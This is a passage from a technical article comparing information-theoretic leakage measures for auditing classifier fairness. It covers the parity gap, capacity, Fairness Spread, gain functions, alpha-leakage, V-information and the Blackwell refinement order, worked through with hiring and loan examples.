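When there are only two possible decisions, the sum is the highest acceptance rate plus the highest rejection rate. The group with the highest rejection rate is the one with the lowest acceptance rate, so

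highest acceptance rate + (1 − lowest acceptance rate) = 1 + parity gap.

Nogueira proves this for two groups, and the same argument works for any number of groups. The capacity of a yes-or-no classifier is therefore log2(1 + parity gap). The capacity is 0.138 bits for the hiring classifier and 0.678 bits for defect B, which approves 90% of the majority and 30% of the minority. Defect B now correctly ranks as worse than the hiring classifier.

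However, log2(1 + parity gap) rises with the parity gap, so capacity ranks yes-or-no classifiers in the same order as the parity gap does. When min-entropy leakage and the parity gap rank two such classifiers differently, the difference is due entirely to group sizes.

Nogueira associates fairness with the direction in which the observer knows the group and guesses the decision. In that direction, a uniform prior on groups makes the ratio equal to 1 plus the parity gap only if the classifier accepts half of all applicants. The hiring classifier accepts 45%, and its ratio is 1.

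Even without group shares, the score still depends on how the auditor divides people into groups. The acceptance rate of a broad age band is an average of the rates of the narrower bands within it, so dividing people more finely can widen the gap between the highest and lowest rates but never narrow it. An auditor who uses ten age bands will therefore get a score at least as high as one who merges them into two. An auditor ranking classifiers should use the same groups for all of them.

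### Decisions with several outcomes

Capacity adds something to the parity gap when a classifier has more than two outcomes. Suppose a lender treats two groups as follows:

| | Rejected | Approved at a high interest rate | Approved at a low interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Group B | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The lender approves 60% of each group, so the parity gap in approvals is zero. The highest probabilities of the three outcomes are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. These add up to 1.3, so the capacity is log₂ 1.3, or about 0.38 bits.

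For two groups, the sum is always 1 plus the total variation distance between their rows of the channel, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries. This is because the larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the absolute difference between them. Over all outcomes, the averages add up to 1 and the half-differences add up to the total variation distance. In the lender's case, the distance is half of 0 + 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.3.

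Total variation distance is also the largest gap between the groups on any yes-or-no question about the outcome. For the lender, that question is whether the applicant was approved at the low rate, and the gap is 30 points. For a yes-or-no classifier, the only useful question is whether the applicant was accepted, so the distance equals the parity gap.

The same calculation works for a score. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* shows that if the score is continuous, the sum becomes an integral of the highest density that any group has at each point. But the distance between two groups' scores can be much larger than the gap in acceptance rates that any cut-off produces. Suppose 10% of group A have low scores, 80% medium and 10% high, while in group B these shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. The total variation distance is 0.6, because medium scores are 60 points more common in group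 A. An employer who accepts everyone above a cut-off can create a gap of at most 30 points, in favour of group A if the cut-off is low and group B if it is high. A 60-point gap would require accepting people with medium scores and rejecting those with low or high ones.

### Fairness Spread

Teuber and Beckert use a uniform prior to measure unfairness in a program whose code an auditor can analyze. Their observer sees the decision and also the unprotected inputs U, such as a credit score. For each value u of those inputs, let gap(u) be the difference between the highest and lowest approval rates across groups. Fairness Spread, written S, is the average of these gaps:

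S = sum over u of P(u) × gap(u).

Teuber and Beckert prove that, if the groups are equally large and independent of U,

S = |G| × V − 1,

where |G| is the number of groups and V is the observer's chance of guessing the group in one try. This follows from the result for yes-or-no decisions. For each u, the sum of the highest probabilities is 1 + gap(u), and a uniform prior divides it by |G|. Averaging over u gives V = (1 + S)/|G|. The definition of S does not include the real group shares, so S stays the same whatever they are, as long as no group is empty.

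Three small loan programs show how the measure works. Each receives an applicant's age group, of which there are ten, and a credit score from 1 to 10, with all scores equally likely:

| Program | Pairs of score and decision that can occur | V | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-only: ignores the credit score | 20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Score-only: ignores age | 10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Two-threshold: requires a higher score from older applicants | 12 | 0.12 | 0.2 |

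Because the programs are deterministic, a tool can find V by counting the pairs of score and decision that occur for at least one age group, then dividing by the number of scores times the number of groups. The two-threshold program requires a score of at least 6 from younger applicants and at least 8 from older ones. Scores of 6 and 7 can therefore lead to either decision and every other score to only one, which makes 12 pairs. Dividing by 100 gives V = 0.12, so S is 10 × 0.12 − 1 = 0.2. If 30% of applicants have a score of 6 or 7, rather than 20%, S rises to 0.3. Each analysis took less than three seconds.

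For the two-threshold program, S equals the parity gap of 20 points, because younger applicants are not worse off at any score. When a program favours different groups at different inputs, S is larger than the parity gap. The program that grants only small loans to one gender and only large loans to the other has a parity gap of zero but an S close to 1. S falls to zero if the program's size limits move far enough that it grants every loan or none.

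### When group membership affects the other inputs

The loan calculations assume that credit scores do not depend on age. Teuber and Beckert remove this assumption by adding a causal model to the program, so that changing a person's group also changes whatever the group influences. S is then zero exactly when the program is counterfactually fair. With two groups, S equals the proportion of people whose decision would change if they belonged to the other group. With more groups, that proportion can be lower than S but not higher.

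In one hypothetical model, a credit score is the sum of an applicant's income and a rating for their postcode, and older people live in postcodes rated 2 points higher on average. S becomes 0.27 for the score-only program and 0.23 for the two-threshold program, reversing their order. The score-only program passes on the advantage older applicants get from their postcodes, while the two-threshold program offsets it with a higher cut-off for them.

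The remaining 0.23 depends on an assumption about which postcode the same person would have had at a different age. Older applicants' ratings are 2 points higher on average and their cut-off is also 2 points higher, so the two-threshold program approves younger and older applicants at the same rate. S is still positive because the model draws a new postcode at random when a person's age changes. S would be zero if each person's postcode rating instead kept the same position relative to others of their age. Data on actual applicants can't settle which assumption is right, because nobody observes where a person would have lived at a different age.

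The order also depends on whether differences due to postcode count as unfair. An auditor who considers them legitimate, perhaps because the applicant's home secures the loan, calculates S with the postcode held fixed. S is then 0 for the score-only program and 0.19 for the two-threshold program.

The 36% figure in the car insurance example is also a Fairness Spread. S is 0.36 for the classifier that uses only engine power and 0 for the counterfactually fair one. In the causal model, aggressiveness adds up to 8 units of engine power and gender adds 3. Changing a driver's gender therefore affects the engine-only classifier as much as moving the driver three-eighths of the way along the aggressiveness scale, which is why S is roughly 0.36.

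### What Fairness Spread ignores

S depends only on the best-treated and worst-treated groups, not on how many groups are treated badly. Suppose a program treats ten equally large groups alike in four-fifths of cases, and in the remaining fifth it refuses one group and approves the other nine. S is 0.2. If the program refuses five groups in those cases, S is still 0.2, although five times as many people lose out.

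Conditional mutual information, I(G;D|U), does distinguish the two programs. In the cases where a program treats groups differently, the mutual information equals the entropy of the decision, so the averages are 0.2 × h(0.1) = 0.09 bits and 0.2 × h(0.5) = 0.20 bits. But it measures how evenly the decision divides the groups, not how many people are affected. If a program refused nine of the ten groups, the average would be 0.09 bits again, because h(0.9) equals h(0.1). A developer who cares about the number of people refused because of their group would do better to count them directly.

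### Balanced error and the four-fifths rule

The link between guessing and the parity gap appeared in the fairness literature before the work of Teuber and Beckert or Nogueira. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) used the balanced error rate to measure how well someone could predict a protected attribute from other data. This rate is 1 minus the balanced accuracy that Aalmoes and colleagues later used. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, its lowest value is therefore (1 − parity gap)/2, or 0.45 for the hiring classifier.

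Feldman and colleagues wanted to certify a dataset without seeing the algorithm that would use it. They reasoned that if nobody can predict the protected attribute accurately enough from a person's other features, no classifier that uses only those features can break the four-fifths rule. The accuracy needed depends on the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate, β. When the ratio of acceptance rates is exactly 0.8, the other group's rate is 1.25β and the gap is β/4, so the balanced error rate is 1/2 − β/8.

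This limit approaches 1/2, the error rate of random guessing, as acceptance rates fall. Acceptance rates of 40% and 50% give a balanced error rate of 0.45. Rates of 4% and 5% have the same ratio but give an error rate of 0.495, which is very hard to tell from chance. Feldman and colleagues warn that an employer could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group without hiring them, which lowers β.

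*The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) gives an exact conversion, which in the notation used here is

ratio of acceptance rates = β / (β + parity gap).

Since β appears in the formula, neither the parity gap nor capacity determines whether a classifier meets the four-fifths rule.

### An observer who wants to guess something else

One objection to capacity is that it describes an imaginary population. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, by Issa, Wagner and Kamath, answers this objection by defining maximal leakage as the largest improvement any observer can achieve in guessing something related to the secret, rather than the secret itself. Maximal leakage has the same formula as capacity, and it holds under the real prior. The size of each group makes no difference as long as the group exists.

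Their proof divides each large group into pieces the size of the smallest one. Applied to defect B, it might work like this. Suppose that applicants come from ten equally common birthplaces, with the majority from nine and the minority from the tenth, and that birthplace affects the decision only through group membership. Out of 1,000 applicants, the outcomes are on average these:

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
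|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine majority birthplaces | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| The minority birthplace | 30 | 70 | 100 |

An observer who guesses birthplaces without seeing any decisions is right 100 times. After seeing the decisions, the observer guesses the same majority birthplace for every approved applicant, which is right 90 times, and the minority birthplace for every rejected applicant, which is right 70 times. That makes 160 correct guesses, or 1.6 times as many as without the decisions. This ratio is 1 plus the parity gap, even though the same decisions do not help an observer who only wants to guess the group.

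Alvim and colleagues reach the same value by changing the observer's reward instead of the question. If a correct guess earns an amount inversely proportional to the group's share, the observer has no reason to favour the majority before seeing the decision. The improvement from seeing the decision then equals the capacity, whatever the group shares are, as long as none is zero.

Maximal leakage partly makes up for min-entropy leakage's lack of a chain rule. If two decisions are independent once the group is known, their combined maximal leakage is at most the sum of their separate maximal leakages. An auditor can therefore calculate an upper bound on the total leakage of a two-stage process by measuring each stage alone, but the bound can be loose. If the hiring classifier made two such decisions about each applicant, the bound would be 0.28 bits and the true value 0.15 bits.

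Issa and colleagues also define conditional maximal leakage, for an observer who already has other information. It uses the worst case rather than the average. For the two-threshold program, the worst case is a credit score of 6 or 7, where the decision reveals whether the applicant is older. The conditional maximal leakage is therefore one bit, the same as for the age-only program. Fairness Spread averages over scores, giving 0.2 for the two-threshold program and 1.0 for the age-only program. An auditor could use conditional maximal leakage to check whether anyone's decision depends completely on age, and Fairness Spread to measure how often this happens.

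### Bayes security

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues also remove the prior from their ratio of error rates by taking the lowest value that any prior can produce, called Bayes security. The ratio is 1 for a perfectly secure system and 0 if the observer always guesses correctly.

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove that this prior gives probability 1/2 to each of the two groups that are easiest to tell apart, and zero to the rest. Bayes security is therefore 1 minus the largest total variation distance between any two groups. For a yes-or-no decision, this equals 1 minus the parity gap, so Bayes security also ranks such classifiers by parity gap. It is 0.9 for the hiring classifier and 0.4 for defect B.

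With more than two groups and more than two outcomes, Bayes security and capacity can disagree. Suppose two banks each offer three types of loan to three groups:

| | Bank 1: loan types X, Y, Z | Bank 2: loan types X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60%, 20%, 20% | 80%, 10%, 10% |
| Group B | 20%, 60%, 20% | 20%, 40%, 40% |
| Group C | 20%, 20%, 60% | 20%, 40%, 40% |

The highest probabilities add up to 1.8 at Bank 1 and 1.6 at Bank 2, so Bank 1 has the higher capacity. But the largest distance between two groups is 0.4 at Bank 1 and 0.6 at Bank 2, so Bank 2 has the worse Bayes security. Capacity is higher at Bank 1 because its loans help distinguish all three groups, while Bank 2 treats groups B and C alike.

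Comparing two groups is closer to how discrimination cases usually work. Feldman and colleagues compare each group with a default group and say that this reflects current legal thinking. But Bayes security cannot rank the individual cases that DICE finds. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues point out that it is always zero for a deterministic program that leaks anything, so every discriminatory case would get the worst possible score.

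### Shannon capacity

The equivalent remedy for mutual information is Shannon capacity, the largest mutual information that any prior can produce. It has no general formula as simple as a sum of highest probabilities, and the prior that produces it is usually not uniform. For the selective employer, who accepts 5% of one group and nobody from the other, mutual information is highest when the first group makes up about 37% of applicants.

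| | Accepts 50% and 40% | Accepts 5% and 0% | Accepts 90% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | 10 points | 5 points | 60 points |
| Min-entropy capacity | 0.138 bits | 0.070 bits | 0.678 bits |
| Mutual information with equal groups | 0.0073 bits | 0.0255 bits | 0.296 bits |
| Shannon capacity | 0.0073 bits | 0.0270 bits | 0.297 bits |

Shannon capacity is close to the mutual information for equal groups in all three cases, so an auditor would lose little by using the simpler equal-groups calculation. Both measures give defect B a high score however small the minority is. But both still rank the selective employer above the one with the ten-point gap, while min-entropy capacity and the parity gap rank them the other way around.

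Min-entropy capacity equals Sibson's mutual information of order infinity, and Shannon's mutual information is the order-one case. *Sibson α-Mutual Information and Its Variational Representations* (2024) describes leakage measures for the orders in between. Alvim and colleagues note that min-entropy capacity is never smaller than Shannon capacity, so a low min-entropy capacity limits mutual information however the population is divided among the groups. Min-entropy leakage loses this guarantee when group sizes differ.

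The two capacities are equal for deterministic channels, which removes the disagreement over DICE's cases. When a network's scores for one person fall into k classes, both capacities are log2(k), because the prior that maximizes mutual information gives every class the same total probability. The applicant with five classes would score 2.32 bits on both measures, and the applicant with four would score 2 bits. Mutual information ranked them in the opposite order only because the uniform prior gave more weight to the larger classes.

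Fairness researchers who limit mutual information generally do not use capacity. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) requires the mutual information between a published output and a sensitive attribute to stay below a threshold ε. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) places the same kind of limit on what a trained model reveals about the sensitive attributes in its training data.

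The strictness of such a limit depends on the group shares. A limit of 0.016 bits would forbid the 15-point gap between equal-sized groups described earlier but allow the 60-point gap that disadvantages a 1% minority. The same limit on Shannon capacity would forbid both.

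## Choosing what the observer sees and wants

Even with group sizes set aside, the observer sees only the decision and has one aim, to name a person's group in a single try. Real observers may know more or want something else. Changing either assumption can reverse the ranking of two defects.

### Gain functions

In 2012, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Smith introduced g-leakage, which replaces the single guess with any decision problem that fits in a table. The table is the gain function. It has a row for each action w that the observer can take and a column for each group g, and the entry gain(w, g) is what the observer earns by taking that action towards a member of that group. (The g in "g-leakage" stands for the gain function, not the group.)

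The observer chooses the action with the highest expected gain. Before seeing the decision, that gain is

V_gain(G) = max over w of sum over g of P(g) × gain(w, g).

After seeing the decision, the observer can choose a different action for each d:

V_gain(G|D) = sum over d of max over w of sum over g of P(g)P(d|g) × gain(w, g).

The g-leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the second quantity to the first. One-guess success is the special case where the actions are group names, a correct name earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0. Other tables can describe an observer who has three tries, wants only part of the secret, or loses something by guessing wrong.

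Alvim and colleagues show a counterpart to Boreale and Pampaloni's result about measures of uncertainty. If a measure changes smoothly with the probabilities, averages over decisions and never falls when the observer sees a decision, it is the expected gain of some observer, although the table may need infinitely many rows.

### A prejudiced employer

Nogueira gives a gain function for a bigoted employer who doesn't want to hire people with HIV:

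| | HIV-positive | HIV-negative |
|---|---|---|
| Hire | −10 | 10 |
| Dismiss | 5 | −1 |

If p is the probability that a candidate is HIV-positive, hiring earns 10 − 20p on average and dismissing earns 6p − 1. The employer therefore dismisses anyone for whom p is above 11/26, or 42.3%.

To calculate a leakage, we also need a prior and a channel. Suppose 10% of candidates are HIV-positive, and the employer can find out whether an insurer's classifier approved each candidate. The classifier has the same rates as defect B, approving 90% of HIV-negative candidates and 30% of HIV-positive ones. Without the insurer's decisions, the employer hires everyone and earns 8 per candidate. With them, the employer knows that a rejected candidate has a 43.75% chance of being HIV-positive, which is just above the threshold, so it dismisses the rejected candidates and earns 8.06 per candidate.

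With defect A's numbers, half of the candidates are HIV-positive, and the insurer approves 40% of them and 50% of the others. The employer dismisses everyone when it can't see the insurer's decisions. It still dismisses everyone after seeing the decisions, because even an approved candidate has a 44.4% chance of being HIV-positive.

| | Defect A's numbers | Defect B's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's gain before | 2 | 8 |
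| Employer's gain after | 2 | 8.06 |
| g-leakage for this employer | 0 bits | 0.011 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.138 bits | 0 bits |

The two observers rank the defects in opposite orders because the one-guess observer changes their mind at 50% suspicion and the employer at 42.3%.

### Whose gains should count?

The employer's gain is a poor measure of harm to candidates. With defect B's numbers, the employer earns only 0.75% more by using the insurer's decisions, but out of 1,000 candidates, 160 lose a job they would otherwise have had, and 70 of those are HIV-positive. The gain is small because the employer was nearly indifferent about hiring these candidates.

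An auditor can't fix this by entering the candidates' losses as the observer's gains, because the observer would then choose whatever does the most harm. If dismissing an HIV-positive person had a gain of 1 and every other outcome had a gain of 0, the best action would be to dismiss everyone, so the leakage would always be zero.

A better method uses two tables, one to predict what the employer will do and another to score the consequences for candidates. The result is no longer a g-leakage, and it can show that a leak reduces harm. Suppose half of 1,000 candidates are HIV-positive, and the insurer approves 90% of the HIV-negative candidates and 30% of the HIV-positive ones. The employer rejects all 1,000 if it can't see the insurer's decisions, but if it can, it hires the 600 approved candidates, including 150 who are HIV-positive.

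Even this method counts only what the employer does with the leaked information. The insurer has also refused cover to 70% of HIV-positive candidates, which harms them whether or not an employer learns of it. In most fairness audits, the refusal itself is the main harm, and an outside observer's gains measure that harm only indirectly.

The last example also shows that g-leakage can exceed capacity when a gain function has negative entries. The employer's gain rises from 2 to 4.7, so the g-leakage is log2(2.35) = 1.23 bits, although the attribute contains only one bit of entropy. Capacity, which is 0.678 bits here, is an upper limit on g-leakage for every gain function without negative entries, but Nogueira's table has two. Adding 10 to every entry removes them without changing any of the employer's choices, and the g-leakage falls to 0.29 bits.

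Alvim and colleagues show that adding a constant to every entry changes the ratio of the gains before and after but not their difference, which is 2.7 in both cases here. They recommend considering the difference when the entries represent money. If every entry is multiplied by a constant, the ratio stays the same and the difference changes.

### Mutual information as a forecaster's gain

Mutual information also measures how much an observer improves at a task, but this observer gives a probability for each group instead of naming one. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the observer gave the true group. A probability of 100% scores 0, 50% scores −1, and 0% scores minus infinity.

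The observer's best strategy is to report their actual probabilities. The average score is then −H(G) before the decision and −H(G|D) after it, and the difference is the mutual information. In the hiring example, the observer first forecasts 50% for each group and always scores −1. After seeing that an applicant was accepted, the observer raises the forecast for group A to 55.6%, and scores −0.85 if the applicant belongs to group A and −1.17 otherwise. Averaged over all applicants, the score rises from −1 to −0.9927, an improvement of 0.0073 bits.

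Alvim and colleagues point out that this gain function needs infinitely many actions, one for each possible forecast, and puts no lower limit on the score. Few real observers face such a task. With two groups, however, mutual information can also be written as a total over many simpler observers, so the rarity of the task is not necessarily a reason to prefer the single guess.

Each of these observers acts against a person when the probability that the person belongs to a given group exceeds a threshold t. Acting scores 1 − t if the person belongs to the group and −t if not, and doing nothing scores 0. Mutual information adds up these observers' improvements across all thresholds from 0 to 1, with weights proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)). One-guess success puts all the weight on t = 50%.

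This explains why the two measures disagree about defect B. A decision made under defect B moves the probability that an applicant belongs to the minority from 10% to either 3.6% or 43.75%. Any observer with a threshold between those two values can use the decision, but one with a threshold of 50% can't. Decisions made under defect A help only observers whose thresholds are between 44.4% and 54.5%, a much narrower range that includes 50%.

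The weights also explain why mutual information gives such high scores to decisions that make an observer certain. A threshold of 1% or 99% has about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%. An auditor who knows what an observer would do, and at what level of suspicion, should use that observer's gain function. When many unknown people could see the decision, mutual information is the safer choice because it includes all of their thresholds, although fairness doesn't require these particular weights.

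### Measures between the two

Liao, Kosut and colleagues (2018), in *Tunable Measures for Information Leakage and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs*, join the two measures with a single adjustable number, α. Their observer gives a forecast and pays a penalty that depends on p, the probability it gave to the true group:

penalty = α/(α − 1) × (1 − p^((α−1)/α)).

The penalty becomes logarithmic as α approaches 1, and becomes 1 − p, the chance of a wrong guess, as α grows without limit. Between these limits, the penalty is finite even for the worst forecast, which gives the true group a probability of zero. When α is 2, the penalty for that forecast is 2.

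The best forecast also changes with α. The observer raises each group's probability to the power α and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises the probability of the most likely group when α is above 1. For an applicant rejected under defect B, the forecast for the minority is 43.75% when α is 1, 37.7% when α is 2, and approaches zero as α grows without bound.

Liao and colleagues define α-leakage from the observer's improvement under this penalty and prove that it equals

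α/(α − 1) × log2( sum over d of N(d) / N ),

where N(d) = (sum over g of (P(g)P(d|g))^α)^(1/α) and N = (sum over g of P(g)^α)^(1/α). It equals mutual information when α is 1 and min-entropy leakage in the limit. The scores for defects A and B move in opposite directions:

| α | Defect A | Defect B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mutual information) | 0.007 bits | 0.124 bits |
| 2 | 0.015 bits | 0.060 bits |
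| 3 | 0.022 bits | 0.029 bits |
| 4 | 0.028 bits | 0.015 bits |
| No limit (min-entropy leakage) | 0.138 bits | 0 bits |

The order changes when α is about 3.3. Group sizes cause much of the disagreement here, but they aren't the only possible cause. Liao and colleagues also define a version that doesn't depend on how common each group is when α is above 1, and they plot two yes-or-no channels whose order still changes with α.

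*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2024) extends the family further by allowing other functions of the probability the observer assigns to the true value. An auditor can use these families to check how much a ranking depends on the measure, but not to choose α, because that choice depends on how much overconfidence harms the observer.

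### Guessing the decision from the group

So far the observer has guessed the group from the decision, which Nogueira calls the privacy flow. In the fairness flow, the observer guesses the decision from the group. *On the Duality of Privacy and Fairness*, a 2023 extended abstract, also treats the two as mirror images.

Nogueira argues that if the fairness flow is zero, belonging to another group doesn't change the chance of approval. That is true when the flow is measured by mutual information, but not when it is measured by an observer's single guess, as the hiring classifier showed. The single-guess measure can be zero even when the gap between groups is much larger than in that example. Suppose a lender approves 95% of one group and 55% of another group of the same size. "Approved" is the best guess for both groups, so an observer who knows an applicant's group is right 75% of the time,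 the same as one who doesn't. The fairness flow is zero, although members of the second group are nine times as likely to be rejected.

The same thing happens whenever the approval rates of all groups are on the same side of 50%, whatever the group sizes. An employer who hires fewer than half of the applicants from each group therefore always has a fairness flow of zero. Defects A and B also change places when the direction changes:

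| | Defect A | Defect B | Approves 95% and 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy flow (min-entropy leakage) | 0.138 bits | 0 bits | 0.485 bits |
| Fairness flow (same measure, other direction) | 0 bits | 0.067 bits | 0 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.007 bits | 0.124 bits | 0.172 bits |

Nogueira proves some limits on how far the two flows can differ. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, if one flow is zero, the other can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most 1.5. The parity gap also limits the fairness flow. If one group's share of applicants is s, knowing the group can multiply the chance of guessing the decision by at most

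1 + 4s(1 − s) × parity gap.

The fairness flow reaches this limit when the classifier approves half of all applicants. For defect B the limit is 1.22, but the flow is 1.05 because the classifier approves 84% of applicants.

A single guess is therefore a poor measure of the fairness flow, even though that direction seems more natural for fairness. Mutual information avoids the problem because it is the same in both directions.

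### A label or a score

Many classifiers calculate a score and accept everyone above a cut-off. Anyone who knows the score and the cut-off can work out the label, so for an observer with unlimited computing ability, the score always leaks at least as much as the label and can leak much more.

In the score distribution from the discussion of capacity, 10% of applicants in group A have low scores, 80% medium and 10% high. In group B, the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. If the groups are equally large and the cut-off splits each group's medium scorers in half, the employer accepts 50% of each group, and the label reveals nothing about an applicant's group. But an observer who sees whether the score is low, medium or high can guess the group correctly 80% of the time, and the mutual information is 0.28 bits.

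Whether this counts as a defect depends on how people use the score. If only the label ever affects applicants, the employer satisfies demographic parity. But if the employer later moves the cut-off to the bottom of the medium range, it will accept 90% of group A and 60% of group B. An auditor can find this risk in advance by measuring the score, but should measure the label to learn how current decisions differ between groups.

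### The decision together with other features

Some unequal treatment is visible only to an observer who knows other facts about the applicant besides the decision. In an extreme case, Teuber and Beckert's loan-size program grants only small loans to one gender and only large loans to the other. The decision alone reveals nothing about the applicant's gender, but anyone who also knows the loan amount can always work it out.

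Adding features can also remove a leak. Suppose a city has two equally large groups, with 70% of group A and 30% of group B living in the north. One lender looks only at postcodes and approves 90% of applicants from the north and 40% from the south. It therefore approves 75% of group A and 55% of group B. Another lender looks only at group membership and approves 75% of group A and 55% of group B wherever they live.

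Both lenders have the same channel from group to decision. The next table compares an observer who sees only the decision with one who already knows the amount or the postcode. It gives the leakage from the decision in each case:

| | Loan-size program | Postcode lender | Group lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-entropy leakage, decision only | 0 bits | 0.263 bits | 0.263 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage, other feature known | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
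| Mutual information, decision only | 0 bits | 0.032 bits | 0.032 bits |
| Mutual information, other feature known | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.027 bits |

Mutual information distinguishes the two lenders once the observer knows the postcode, but min-entropy leakage doesn't. An observer who knows that an applicant lives in the north can already guess "group A" and be right 70% of the time, and the group lender's decision never changes that guess. Extra knowledge about a person can thus hide a defect from the one-guess observer, just as unequal group sizes do. Fairness Spread, which gives the groups equal weight at each postcode, would be 0.2 for the group lender and zero for the postcode lender.

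### Proxies

For the postcode lender, the postcode is a proxy, a feature that carries information about the protected attribute into the decision. Engine power is the proxy in the car insurance example. Alvim and colleagues study this kind of indirect leak using a well-known example from privacy research. Publishing the average height of Lithuanian women reveals Alan Turing's height to anyone who knows he was two inches taller than that average, although the statistic is not about him.

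They prove that such a leak can never exceed the capacity of the channel the system uses, whatever correlations exist. The postcode lender's channel runs from postcode to decision and has a capacity of log2(1.5) = 0.585 bits, so its decisions can't leak more than that about any group. The lender's 20-point parity gap is the 40-point difference in where the groups live times the 50-point difference in approval rates between north and south. A lender can narrow the gap by relying less on postcodes, even if it can't change where people live.

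A correlation between group and decision therefore doesn't show that a classifier uses the protected attribute. Taking other features into account helps but doesn't settle the question. Suppose an auditor of the postcode lender knows applicants' incomes but not their postcodes. The decision may still reveal group membership among people with the same income, and the auditor could mistake this for direct use of the attribute.

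Letting the observer see the postcode can also cause the opposite error, hiding real use of the protected attribute. If everyone in the north belonged to group A and everyone in the south to group B, a decision would reveal nothing more about the group to someone who knew the postcode, even if it came from the group lender, which uses only the protected attribute. An auditor could not tell from the data alone which of the two features the lender used, and would have to examine the program or run it with one feature changed at a time.

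The distinction matters most when the law or a company's policy treats the two cases differently, or when a developer needs to know what to repair. It matters less to applicants from group B, whose approval rate is 55% at both lenders.

### Observers with limited computing ability

All the measures so far assume an observer who makes the best possible use of what they see. This assumption is realistic for a yes-or-no decision, where the observer needs only a small table of probabilities. It is less realistic for a long text or for a representation, the list of numbers that a neural network converts its input into. A representation may contain information about gender that a simple program can't extract.

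V-information, which Yilun Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures what a limited observer can learn. It keeps the logarithmic score but allows only forecasts from a chosen family V of models, such as linear ones:

V-information = (best average score in V when seeing the data) − (best average score in V without the data).

If V contains every possible forecast, this equals mutual information. For a smaller family, an auditor can estimate it by training the best model in the family to predict the attribute and comparing its score with the score of a model that ignores the data.

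Low V-information guarantees much less than low mutual information. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) studies methods that alter a representation until a linear model can no longer predict a protected attribute from it. Researchers had assumed that a linear classifier trained on the altered representation could not use the attribute.

Ravfogel and colleagues give a counterexample with two-dimensional data. Four equally large clusters of people each occupy one quarter of a graph. The top-right and bottom-left clusters belong to group A, and the other two to group B. No straight line separates the groups, and a linear observer can do no better than guess 50% for everyone. But a linear classifier with four classes can give each quarter its own label. A linear observer who sees these labels as separate yes-or-no inputs can learn which two belong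 to group A. The V-information rises from zero to almost one bit, although the labels add no information to the data.

Processing data cannot add information about the attribute, so mutual information could never increase in this way. But processing can make existing information usable to a limited observer. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the classifier has only two classes, provided that the observer's model is linear and can output only two probabilities. A two-way sentiment classifier would meet the two-class condition, but a classifier that sorts applicants into several occupations would not.

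Adversarial debiasing has a similar weakness. It trains a classifier together with a second model, which is trained to predict the protected attribute from the classifier's output or representation, and it penalizes the classifier when the second model succeeds. The second model is a real observer with limited power, so if it fails, a more powerful model might still succeed. An equally simple model might also succeed if it is given the classifier's final labels instead of its representation.

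## When every measure gives the same ranking

Some pairs of classifiers keep the same order whatever the observer wants and however common each group is. Suppose one employer accepts 60% of group A and 30% of group B (60/30 for short), while the employer in the running example accepts 50% and 40% (50/40). Anyone who sees the 60/30 employer's decisions can turn them into 50/40 decisions without knowing which group an applicant belongs to. They pick 19 in every 30 acceptances at random and keep them, turn the other acceptances into rejections, and turn 3 in every 10 rejections into acceptances. With 500 applicants in each group, the average numbers are:

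| | Accepted at first | Acceptances kept | Rejections turned into acceptances | Accepted in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 190 | 60 | 250 |
| Group B | 150 | 95 | 105 | 200 |

An observer of the 60/30 employer can therefore do anything that an observer of the 50/40 employer can do, so no sensible measure of leakage could rank 50/40 as more severe.

### The refinement order

One channel dominates another if someone can produce the second by randomly processing the decisions of the first. In symbols, there must be a table R(d′|d), giving the probability of turning decision d into decision d′, such that for every group g

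P₂(d′|g) = sum over d of P₁(d|g) × R(d′|d).

The table R must be the same for every group, because the person doing the processing sees only the decision. Security researchers call this relation refinement and say that the second channel refines the first. Statisticians call it the Blackwell order, after David Blackwell, who proved the central theorem about it in 1953 (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014, *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*). The theorem states that one channel refines another exactly when it gives the observer at least as high an expected gain for every prior and every gain function.

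The earlier argument about the two employers is one half of the proof. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) give the general version in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*. An observer of the dominant channel can always process its output with R and then use the best strategy for the other channel.

The other half is harder, but its main idea is geometric. The channels that someone could produce by processing the first one form a convex set, because tossing a coin to choose between two ways of processing is itself a way of processing. If the second channel lies outside this set, a flat boundary separates it from the set. The boundary corresponds to a table of weights, one for each group and decision, and the second channel has a higher weighted total than any channel in the set. Dividing each weight by the group's share turns the table into a gain function, with one action for each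 of the second classifier's decisions. An observer of the second classifier who takes the matching action each time gains more on average than any observer of the first classifier can. So if the first channel does not dominate the second, at least one observer would rather see the second.

In security, the theorem started as a conjecture. According to *Abstract Hidden Markov Models* (2017), researchers first proved many special cases, and the complete proof for channels built on earlier work by Annabelle McIver.

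Mutual information also respects the refinement order, since processing a decision cannot add information about the group. Min-entropy leakage and both kinds of capacity respect it too. Alvim and colleagues explain why exceptions are rare. They prove that a measure that averages over decisions violates the order, by scoring some processed channel above the original, if and only if it sometimes gives a negative leakage.

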